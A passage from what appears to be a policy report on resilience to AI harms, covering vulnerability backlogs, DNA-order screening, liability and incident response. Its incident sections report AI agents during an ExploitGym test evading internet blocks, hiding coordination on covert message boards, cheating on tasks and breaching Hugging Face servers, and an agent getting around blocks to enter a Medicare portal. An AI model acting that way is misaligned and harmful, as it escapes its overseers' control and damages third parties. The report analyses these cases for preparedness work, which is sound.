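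The backlog has grown even though repairs have sped up. In June the same count stood at 1,596 findings reported and 97 repaired, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Since then maintainers have repaired roughly 115 a month, while Anthropic has reported more than 700 a month. At that rate of repair, clearing the 4,458 unrepaired findings would take about three years even if Anthropic reported no more. The true figure is probably lower, because some reports are mistaken or repeat others, and some repairs go uncounted.

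Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, doubts that the programme has achieved as much as Anthropic claims. He checked the programme's public ledger of individual findings. In November it had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 217 were marked as fixed, about a third of the 629 fixes reported on Anthropic's dashboard. The counts also differed in September, when Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard.

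Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Headline counts of serious flaws based on the model's own ratings are therefore probably too high. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by November, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor.

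Even correct reports of software flaws can overwhelm the maintainers who receive them. Eleven of 23 critical open-source projects have only one or two maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that its private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now receives about 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. Both examples come from Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

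OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more effort into the repairs. In one part, Patch the Planet, outside security experts check each finding, remove duplicates and test a repair before the maintainers see it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 projects, 1,885 issues found, 661 repairs written and 458 accepted by maintainers. The accepted repairs amount to 24% of the issues, about twice the share that maintainers have repaired in Anthropic's count. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI works with fewer projects and a maintainer can accept a repair well before releasing it. But the difference is plausible, because maintainers can deal with a tested repair more quickly than with a bare report.

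Access to OpenAI's models depends on who the defender is. When OpenAI published *Daybreak* (2026) in June, most approved defenders could use GPT-5.5, but only verified specialists could use a more capable version that refused fewer requests. In September the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that priority goes to defenders with little money, including local governments, water and electricity suppliers and regional banks. The subsidy consists of access, training and technical support rather than cash, so a small water company still needs somebody with time to install the fixes.

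Others are trying to supply that labour. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested fixes, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. A clearinghouse can merge duplicate reports and forward the most urgent first, so maintainers don't each have to do the same sorting.

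Attackers may still gain more from AI than defenders. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. The slow pace of repairs supports his view, but the record of actual attacks so far supports it less. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, but that the number attackers used was not growing from year to year. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that AI did not directly cause the breaches his company, Mandiant, investigated in 2025.

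Both records mostly predate the wide availability of strong models. GLM-5.3's weights came out only at the end of August 2026, so attackers had no open model that good at exploits during the period Garrity describes. The defenders' early access was therefore useful, but much of what they found was still unrepaired when the adaptation buffer ended. Defenders have to repair every flaw that matters, because an attacker needs only one that works.

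### Screening orders for DNA

AI can give advice on making a pathogen, but somebody still has to obtain the biological material. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, who make it from a sequence the customer submits online. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. An order for part of a dangerous virus might be legitimate from a vaccine laboratory but not from an unknown buyer with no research address.

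Most of the rules on screening gene synthesis orders are weak or voluntary. A US framework from 2024 told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, says its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

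In a study in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI design tools to produce thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins. They changed each protein's sequence in ways that might preserve its harmful function. Screening software missed many of the altered versions at first. After its developers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work. The whole study took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

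To test suppliers, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with the FBI's knowledge and ordered disguised, non-infectious fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Of these, 36 sent them. Good software therefore offers little protection if suppliers don't use it or don't follow up on its warnings. The test involved only one virus, and practice may have improved since it took place in 2023.

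Attackers can also buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, that they all sell the same amount, and that screening catches 90% of bad orders. If attackers choose suppliers at random, screening stops 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of their orders. If they can find the other 20% of suppliers and order from them instead, it stops almost none. Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement.

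| How attackers choose a supplier | Attackers stopped if 80% of suppliers screen | Attackers stopped if all suppliers screen |
|---|---|---|
| At random, one attempt | 72% | 90% |
| Half at random, half where nobody screens | 36% | 90% |
| Always where nobody screens | 0% | 90% |
| At random, up to three attempts | 37% | 73% |

Better screening software cannot solve this problem by itself. If the suppliers that already screen improved their detection from 90% to 99%, they would stop 79% of random orders but still none from attackers who use suppliers that don't screen. If the remaining 20% of suppliers also screened, with 90% detection, the share of those attackers' orders that is stopped would rise from zero to 90%. A law that covers every supplier is therefore more valuable than its effect on random orders suggests.

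The last row of the table assumes that each supplier keeps its refusals to itself and that every attempt has an independent chance of success. If suppliers reported suspicious orders to each other and to the police, the first refusal could end the attempt, and screening would again stop 72% or 90%. However, some of the reported customers would be honest scientists who had filled in a form badly. Owners of desktop machines that print DNA can also avoid suppliers' screening, because they don't have to order from a supplier. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, but only a rule that covers all manufacturers would keep buyers from switching to machines without it.

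Displacement also happens in cybersecurity. Mandiant found that email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025 as automatic filters improved, while phishing by telephone rose to 11%. These are shares of all intrusions, so they don't show whether the total fell. A defence can still be worthwhile if it pushes attackers towards a slower or more expensive method. A phone call used to take a criminal far more time than an email, but AI voices are reducing that difference.

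### Clean air and stockpiles

Screening offers no protection once a pathogen gets through, so a society also needs defenses that work against any pathogen. Many of the most dangerous infections spread through shared indoor air. Ventilation replaces that air, filters remove particles from it, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages the microbes in it. All three work even if no one knows which pathogen is spreading or who released it.

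Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates the skin, is well established as a way to kill bacteria in the air. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and switched on far-UVC lamps. The number of live bacteria in the air fell by 98%, as much as if fans had replaced the air 184 times an hour. Hospitals usually replace the air between six and 12 times an hour.

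The effect on people is less certain, because they also catch infections in places without lamps. During a 1941 measles epidemic, about 13% of susceptible children in Pennsylvania schools with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with about 54% in schools without them. Later school studies found smaller benefits or none, possibly because children also infected each other on buses. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections in its main analysis.

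How much clean air slows an outbreak depends on its coverage. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average (a reproduction number of 3), and 70% of these infections happen in shared buildings such as schools, offices and shops. If clean air prevents 80% of the infections in those buildings, it prevents 56% of all infections, and the reproduction number falls to about 1.3. The outbreak still grows, but much more slowly. If the reproduction number had started at 2, it would fall to about 0.9 and the outbreak would die out.

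Building owners pay for air-cleaning equipment and electricity, but most of the benefit goes to the people who use the building and to those they would otherwise have infected. Owners therefore have a reason to spend too little, and a government might need to set standards or offer subsidies. Clean air also has a political advantage over defences that are useful only during an attack, because it may reduce colds and influenza every winter.

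Stockpiles protect people during the months before a vaccine is ready. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days. Even that is a long time for nurses, lorry drivers and power station staff to work without protection, and society has trouble functioning if they stay at home.

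In 2020, the United States' stockpile held roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require, partly because the country had not replaced most of those it handed out in 2009. Reusable respirators could make a reserve cheaper. Protecting 10 million essential workers for 100 shifts would cost $750 million with a new 75-cent disposable respirator each shift, or $300 million plus replacement filters with one $30 reusable respirator per worker. Someone also has to store the respirators near the workers and check that they fit.

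### Measures that cover everyone

Road safety is a common model for measures that protect a whole population. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars gained seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, while governments enforced speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. These changes overlapped, so the overall fall does not show how much each contributed.

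Secure default settings protect people who do nothing. A phone that installs security fixes overnight protects an owner who has never heard of them. In 2021 Google turned on two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password, for more than 150 million users. It reported that break-ins to their accounts fell by half. The figure is Google's own, but it comes from real accounts rather than a laboratory. OpenClaw, by contrast, left its isolation feature optional, and the public configurations that researchers examined did not use it.

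The manufacturer pays to design and support a secure default, and users put up with small inconveniences, such as forgetting a second device they need to log in. A company may hesitate to add such a default if it makes the product more awkward to use than a rival's. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by requiring secure defaults and security updates for connected products sold in the EU. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. All competitors then bear the cost, and probably pass much of it on to customers.

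Liability makes somebody pay for harm they could have prevented. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to watch for suspicious payments. A new EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, for products sold from December 2026. It exempts free open-source software developed outside a business, since volunteers would otherwise have a strong reason to stop maintaining it.

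More liability does not always produce more safety. In the United States, manufacturers of small aircraft stop being liable for accidents once an aircraft is 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14% after that age, apparently because owners took more care when they could no longer sue. Liability therefore works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That may be the developer for a weakness in a hosted model, or the hospital for an unpatched computer. A criminal who uses an open-weight model will probably never pay damages, and the model's developer may be in another country.

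Insurance spreads the cost of an attack across many customers' premiums. It can also prevent attacks if insurers charge less to firms that keep separate backups and install security updates quickly, but the evidence for this is weak. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than its supporters hoped. Insurers often lacked the data to judge which precautions worked, and competition had kept their requirements low.

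Monoculture could also make losses from AI harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million covers the claims in all but about one year in 600. If the losses always happen together, the expected loss is the same, but once in a hundred years the insurer owes $10 billion. Private insurers would probably exclude that event or charge a great deal to cover it, which would leave the government to pay.

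Public education tries to change how people respond to harmful messages. Employers and governments pay for the training, and employees spend time on it. Companies often train staff by sending them fake phishing messages, with disappointing results. In a 2025 study of about 19,500 employees at a San Diego hospital system, trained employees were only 1.7% less likely to fail a phishing test than untrained ones. AI makes this training harder because fluent AI-written messages lack the spelling mistakes that people learned to look for.

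Education seems more promising when it teaches one simple action instead of general suspicion. A family can agree to hang up and call back on a known number whenever a relative asks for money, which works even if they cannot recognise a cloned voice. An employee can report a suspicious message with a single click. In a Swiss study by Lain and colleagues (2022), a large company's training pages did not make staff less likely to click on phishing links, but staff reports identified new phishing campaigns quickly, so one alert employee can help protect thousands of others.

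Harm reduction accepts that some risky or harmful behaviour will continue and tries to make it less damaging. The term comes from drug policy, where clinics offer clean needles and substitute medicines to people who will keep using drugs. In a 2017 review of mostly observational studies, Platt and colleagues found that people who received substitute medicines had about half the risk of catching hepatitis C. A similar approach to AI would include fast removal of sexual deepfakes, crisis support for distressed chatbot users and short delays on unusual payments. A US law now requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request.

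Delaying payments to prevent fraud also burdens honest customers. Suppose a bank holds each first payment to a new recipient for a day, and half of fraud victims realise their mistake in that time. If fraudsters would have taken $10 million in 1,000 transfers, the delay saves $5 million. If it also holds up five million honest payments, the bank's customers save an average of $1 for each payment delayed. People would disagree about whether that is worthwhile, so the bank could limit the delay to large transfers. There is hardly any direct evidence yet on how well such measures work against AI-enabled harm, although fraud controls would be fairly easy to test.

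### Careless release and unequal protection

Better protection could encourage developers to release dangerous models earlier. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued in 1975 that drivers with safer cars took more risks and endangered pedestrians. Later research generally found that seat belts still saved many lives, so the extra risk-taking offset only part of the benefit. A developer is more tempted than a driver to take risks, because it earns the money from an early release while other people suffer most of the harm.

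Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes raise this problem in a mild form. Both companies build the models that make hacking easier, and they also sell the tools they give defenders. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards, so in that case the company combined protection with restraint. To keep the two together, a regulator could require developers to show that particular defences are finished before they release a model. The number of repairs installed would be better evidence than the number of flaws found or the money promised.

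A model released in one country also affects people in countries that had no part in preparing for it. OpenAI's partner governments in June were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain, along with EU institutions. OpenAI says its $1 billion subsidy starts with the United States, and its half-price access for government bodies is also for American ones. Anthropic's partners are more widely spread, and the company wants to reach further. But defenders abroad also depend on American policy. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable customer access to its new model, Claude Fable 5.

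Poorer countries benefit from some of this work. A fix to open-source software is free to everyone, and a phone's secure default settings work the same way in every country. Other measures are much harder to adopt. Installing fixes takes trained staff, and old or unlicensed software may no longer receive them. Stockpiles, clean air and crisis services need money and working institutions, which take years to build. A power company with few engineers may also take much longer to restore service after an attack.

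Displacement can make the inequality worse. Suppose 100 gangs each defraud one victim a month, with 50 targeting a rich country and 50 a poor one. If the rich country learns to block 90% of attempts and the gangs don't change targets, the monthly total falls from 100 victims to 55. If the 50 gangs targeting the rich country switch to the poor one instead, the total is still 100, and the poor country has twice as many victims as before. Language barriers and a lack of local knowledge used to limit such moves, but AI translation makes them easier.

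Rich countries have a selfish reason to help other countries with biosecurity in particular, since a pathogen released anywhere can reach them and a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders can sell to buyers abroad. Paying for screening in the last few countries that lack it may protect rich countries more than improving their own systems would. Similarly, developers who justify releasing an open-weight model by pointing to the defences of a few rich countries leave out most of the people it could harm.

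## Responding to incidents and testing preparedness

Some attacks and accidents will get past every defence, and how far the harm spreads depends on how quickly people respond. A response has six steps. Someone detects the problem and notifies those who can act on it. Responders contain the harm, trace where it came from and whom it reached, and restore normal service. Finally, they publish what happened so that others can protect themselves.

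These steps can conflict. A hospital that wipes an infected server contains the attack but may destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in, so responders try to copy the data first. A bank that traces a new fraud completely before warning other banks leaves those banks' customers exposed. With a diffuse risk, warning others should usually take priority over tracing, because a warning can protect people the attackers have not reached yet.

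### A target from public health

Public health has a standard for response speed called 7-1-7, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet* in 2021. A country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete its first response within seven days of notification. The first response includes sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, starting treatment and setting up a body to coordinate the work.

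Bochner and colleagues (2023) checked 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against the target. Responders met the detection target in 54% of cases, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%. They met all three in only 27%. If success at each step were independent, they would have met all three in about 19% of cases, so events that went well at one step were somewhat more likely to go well at the next.

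The study measured speed rather than lives saved, and the start date of an outbreak is often an estimate. The study is mainly useful for showing which step is slowest. A country that detects outbreaks in three days but takes two weeks to send investigators should spend its money on investigators, not on more detection laboratories.

Seven days is far too long for some AI incidents. The target allows 15 days in total, and an outbreak that doubles weekly grows about 4.4-fold in that time. If cases double every 1.7 days, as in the earlier epidemic example, they grow about 450-fold. To limit growth to 4.4-fold, responders would need to finish in about 3.6 days, with about 41 hours to detect the problem, six hours to notify and 41 hours to respond.

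### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident so far began with a July 2026 test in which OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

The agents found a way to leave each other notes in an internal service that OpenAI had provided for downloading software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on 8 July on what became the main message board. More than 50 agents joined within a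 few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and they divided the work among themselves. While one coordinator was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments.

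METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the correct answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied four private collections of code. The damage to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all of which seemed related to tests of this kind.

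OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come mainly from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents get around the block on internet access; at about this time, an internal team notices the notes and some forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
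| 5 July | After an outage, the security team finds that agents have taken over the download service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
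| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The problem in May and June was more a failure to pass signals to people who understood them than a lack of signals. OpenAI says the managers who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen it weeks earlier. Their repairs wiped the board and closed the routes they knew about. Agents then built a new board within about two and a half days of the service's return.

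The new board also shows how hard it can be to clean up after contagion among agents. OpenAI notes that the agents that built it ran on a model trained while the first board was in use. Clearing the shared files did not remove what the model had learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore had to deal with the files, the access rights and the models.

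The attack spread as agents read each other's messages, but a reproduction number cannot be calculated from the figures because part of the growth came from additional agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Activity then dropped on 12 July because many agents' runs ended, though METR could not establish why. OpenAI did not begin its response until a week later, but an analyst looking only at the number of messages might have credited the drop to a successful response.

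METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models and could remove confidential details from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report acknowledges. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the attack, so the history of missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Its account is unflattering enough to be credible. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios interprets it as showing that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

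### What Hugging Face could do alone

Hugging Face contained the attack before identifying its source. According to Dubach's summary of the company's technical timeline, Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they entered its production systems. Three days later, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had closed the original flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. AI had helped it notice the attack by picking out related warnings from many routine ones.

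AI also helped with the tracing, but only after a delay. The company wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the hosted models it tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

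Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one. A small hospital may not have the hardware or staff to run it. AI companies could instead approve emergency responders in advance and give them versions of their models that refuse fewer requests, as OpenAI already does for some defenders. Companies need to approve responders before an attack, because this attack was over in less time than a two-day identity check would have taken.

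Finding the source took evidence from both companies. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer because it was worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Hugging Face's early disclosure helped OpenAI know whom to contact when it found the credentials.

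### The Medicare breach

The second incident was smaller, but the response was much slower. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. According to Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026), Australia's defence minister said the portal held combined statistics and no individual medical histories. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks and found a way around them.

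Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. It told the government on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email on the afternoon of 11 September.

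The agency's analysts began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed the flaw the next day. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The public learned of it on 24 September, more than three months after it happened.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, so the delay may have done little damage. It was still dangerous, because anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it during the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email. The government's own monitoring had missed the intrusion, so Australia might never have found out if OpenAI had not searched its old records.

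### Scoring the two cases

The table compares both incidents with the 7-1-7 target. The scoring is only an illustration, because the target was not designed for software and two cases are too few to show how prepared anyone is. For the Hugging Face attack, timing starts on 11 July, when agents entered the company's systems.

| Step | Hugging Face's response | OpenAI's response to the same attack | Medicare breach |
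|---|---|---|---|
| Detect within 7 days | 2 days: met | 8 days: missed | Up to 55 days until OpenAI recorded it: missed |
| Notify within 1 day | Told the police within 3 days, exact date unknown | 1 day: met | At least 29 days: missed |
| Complete first response within 7 days | Main repairs within 3 days: met | Most steps within 5 days, the last on day 9: narrowly missed | Flaw confirmed in 5 days, national coordinator told after 9: missed |

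OpenAI's last action was to shut down a remaining copy of a related model, which it found on 29 July. A more lenient judge might ignore that copy because hardly anyone was using it. OpenAI would then pass the third step, but Hugging Face had already ended the attack before OpenAI began to respond.

The scores also depend on which date counts as the start of the incident. If OpenAI's incident began on 26 May, when agents first broke through to the internet, the company's alert on 19 July came 54 days later. But an internal team had noticed some of the activity at about the time it began. On that reading, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but failed to notify the right people for at least 40 days. Clearer rules about whom to tell would address that failure, whereas more detection alone would have added to the warnings that nobody acted on.

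OpenAI has since set much shorter targets. It wants its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers. These measures suit the speed of agents better than 7-1-7 does, but they would interrupt some research. If 20 severe alerts a month were false and each stopped a test for three hours, OpenAI would lose 60 hours of testing a month, a small loss compared with the July attack.

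### When nobody owns the response

At least five organisations other than OpenAI were involved in the Hugging Face incident. The agents exploited software made by JFrog, stored files with an unnamed company, and used an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal. Hugging Face was the main victim, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped investigate. Each organisation could see or repair only part of the problem. Hugging Face knew about the attack but had no control over the machines running it, and OpenAI, which could stop the agents, did not know it should.

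Each company should handle the part of the response it controls. The developer running the agents should stop them, and each platform should cut off access to its own systems without waiting to learn who is responsible. The software maker should repair the flaw and warn its other customers. Somebody also has to combine the evidence and decide who else needs a warning. No company has a clear duty to do that, and a company that fears a lawsuit has reason not to volunteer.

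Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police as the work of an unknown intruder. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether the complaint would stand, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Schneier asks why prosecutors did not charge OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A court convicted the worm's creator although he had not meant to cause damage. But he had deliberately released a program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it intended its agents to stay inside the test. Schneier also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If so,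 a government that suspects a foreign attack needs a fast way to ask whether it was an accident.

The arrangements that existed by late 2026 covered parts of the problem:

- Within companies, OpenAI is adding rules to its incident plan that say which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond and who can order a shutdown.
- Between companies, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and flaws. Most potential victims are not members.
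- Between companies and government, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents in January 2025. Sharing is voluntary, while the reporting duties in California and the EU are binding but narrow.
- In Australia, the government set up a task force and a rapid review after the Medicare breach, and Information Age reports that the case has strengthened its plans for an AI safety law in 2027.

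None of these gives one body the authority to direct several companies during an attack. Governments could name a national coordinator with a phone line staffed around the clock, and require developers to call as soon as they suspect that their agents have entered someone else's system. In the Medicare case, this would have avoided the public inbox and the nine days it took for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office. The requirement would also cause false alarms, so it should let developers report a suspicion without admitting fault.

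Investigations after an incident also depend on goodwill. OpenAI invited METR in. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents and be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner. Aviation treaties specify in advance which country leads a crash investigation. Australia and the United States have no similar agreement on who should investigate an American agent in an Australian system.

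Both cases were easier to handle than many diffuse incidents would be. One identifiable company ran all the agents, had records of what they did and could shut them down. If thousands of people attacked hospitals with private copies of an open-weight model, there would be no equivalent of OpenAI to contact. Hospitals and the companies that serve them would be in Hugging Face's position on 13 July, except that cutting off one attacker would not stop the others. A coordinator would then be most useful for telling other hospitals what had worked at the first one.

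### Whether preparedness has improved

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, judged in 2026 that efforts to make society more resilient to AI were uneven and largely untested. Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore that May reached a similar view. They had previously divided AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. They added societal resilience as a fourth area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

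The group, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, wants research on resilience to prioritize monitoring groups of agents for coordinated misuse, repairing flaws in critical infrastructure faster, screening DNA orders worldwide and sharing reports of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks. It also wants a way to identify agents and trace their actions. No government or company has to fund this research. The group added that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had stronger reasons to use them. OpenAI's unused warnings are a fair example.

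To know whether such work is helping, a government needs a way to measure its preparedness. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability means background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term steps, such as training more security specialists or requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders.

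None of these can be measured directly, so the framework uses indirect indicators. For coping with cyberattacks, it suggests measures such as how quickly organisations install security patches and how many security professionals a country has. The number of GitHub users could serve as a rough guide to the number of security professionals. GitHub users are easy to count, but a country with many programmers may still have hospitals with no security staff on duty at weekends.

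Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data. They gave no overall score because they had no agreed standard for adequate resilience and no comparable results from other countries. They also found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use, and some of their data were out of date. Even so, they identified several weaknesses in Australia's resilience, including poor adherence to good cybersecurity practice across government. The Medicare breach about a year later is only weak evidence for the method, because the same criticism would fit many governments.

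Combining indicators into one score can also be misleading. A country might score 100 for detecting attacks, 10 for notifying the right people and 100 for repairing systems. Its average would be 70, but its repair teams would often start too late to help. Each step depends on the one before it, so planners can learn more from the lowest score than from the average.

Such scores may be informative about countries in general but badly wrong about one of them, as the Global Health Security Index shows. The index, which Gandhi and colleagues used for biological risks, ranked the United States first in 2019, but more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) nonetheless found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for age and under-reporting.

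### Exercises and comparisons

Exercises test how people act, not what resources they have. In the simplest kind, officials sit around a table and talk through an imagined attack. CISA held one on AI incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. Such a discussion can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to take charge, but not that an important email would go unread for a day and a half.

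A government could run an unannounced drill by sending a realistic warning to an agency's public inbox at 2.42 in the morning and recording when someone reads it, when the national coordinator hears about it and when a technician starts work. Judging by the record of the real event, Services Australia would have taken about 36 hours to read the warning and nine days to get it to the national coordinator. The drill costs almost nothing, and the government can repeat it after changing the procedure.

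Exercises achieve little if nobody acts on the results. In 2016 the British government simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. By June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it had fully implemented only eight. The number of lessons implemented would have been a better sign of preparedness than the fact that the exercise took place.

People also tend to rehearse the last disaster. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitoring after learning of the attack, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. A stronger test would use new kinds of misbehaviour, chosen by outsiders and unknown to the people who built the monitoring.

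To find out whether a measure has worked, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it. Suppose a group of hospitals receives help with security, and its average time to install security patches falls from 40 days to 25. If similar hospitals without help improve from 42 days to 35 over the same period, the help probably caused only about eight days of the 15-day improvement, because the other seven would have happened anyway. Since money for such programmes usually arrives in stages, governments could choose at random which hospitals get help first and compare them with those still waiting.

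These comparisons are hard to make with only a few drills. If the true pass rate among agencies were 50% before a reform and 70% after it, an evaluator would need about 90 drills before and 90 after to have a good chance of detecting the change. Evaluators can usually detect a change with fewer drills if they record how long each step took instead of whether the agency passed.

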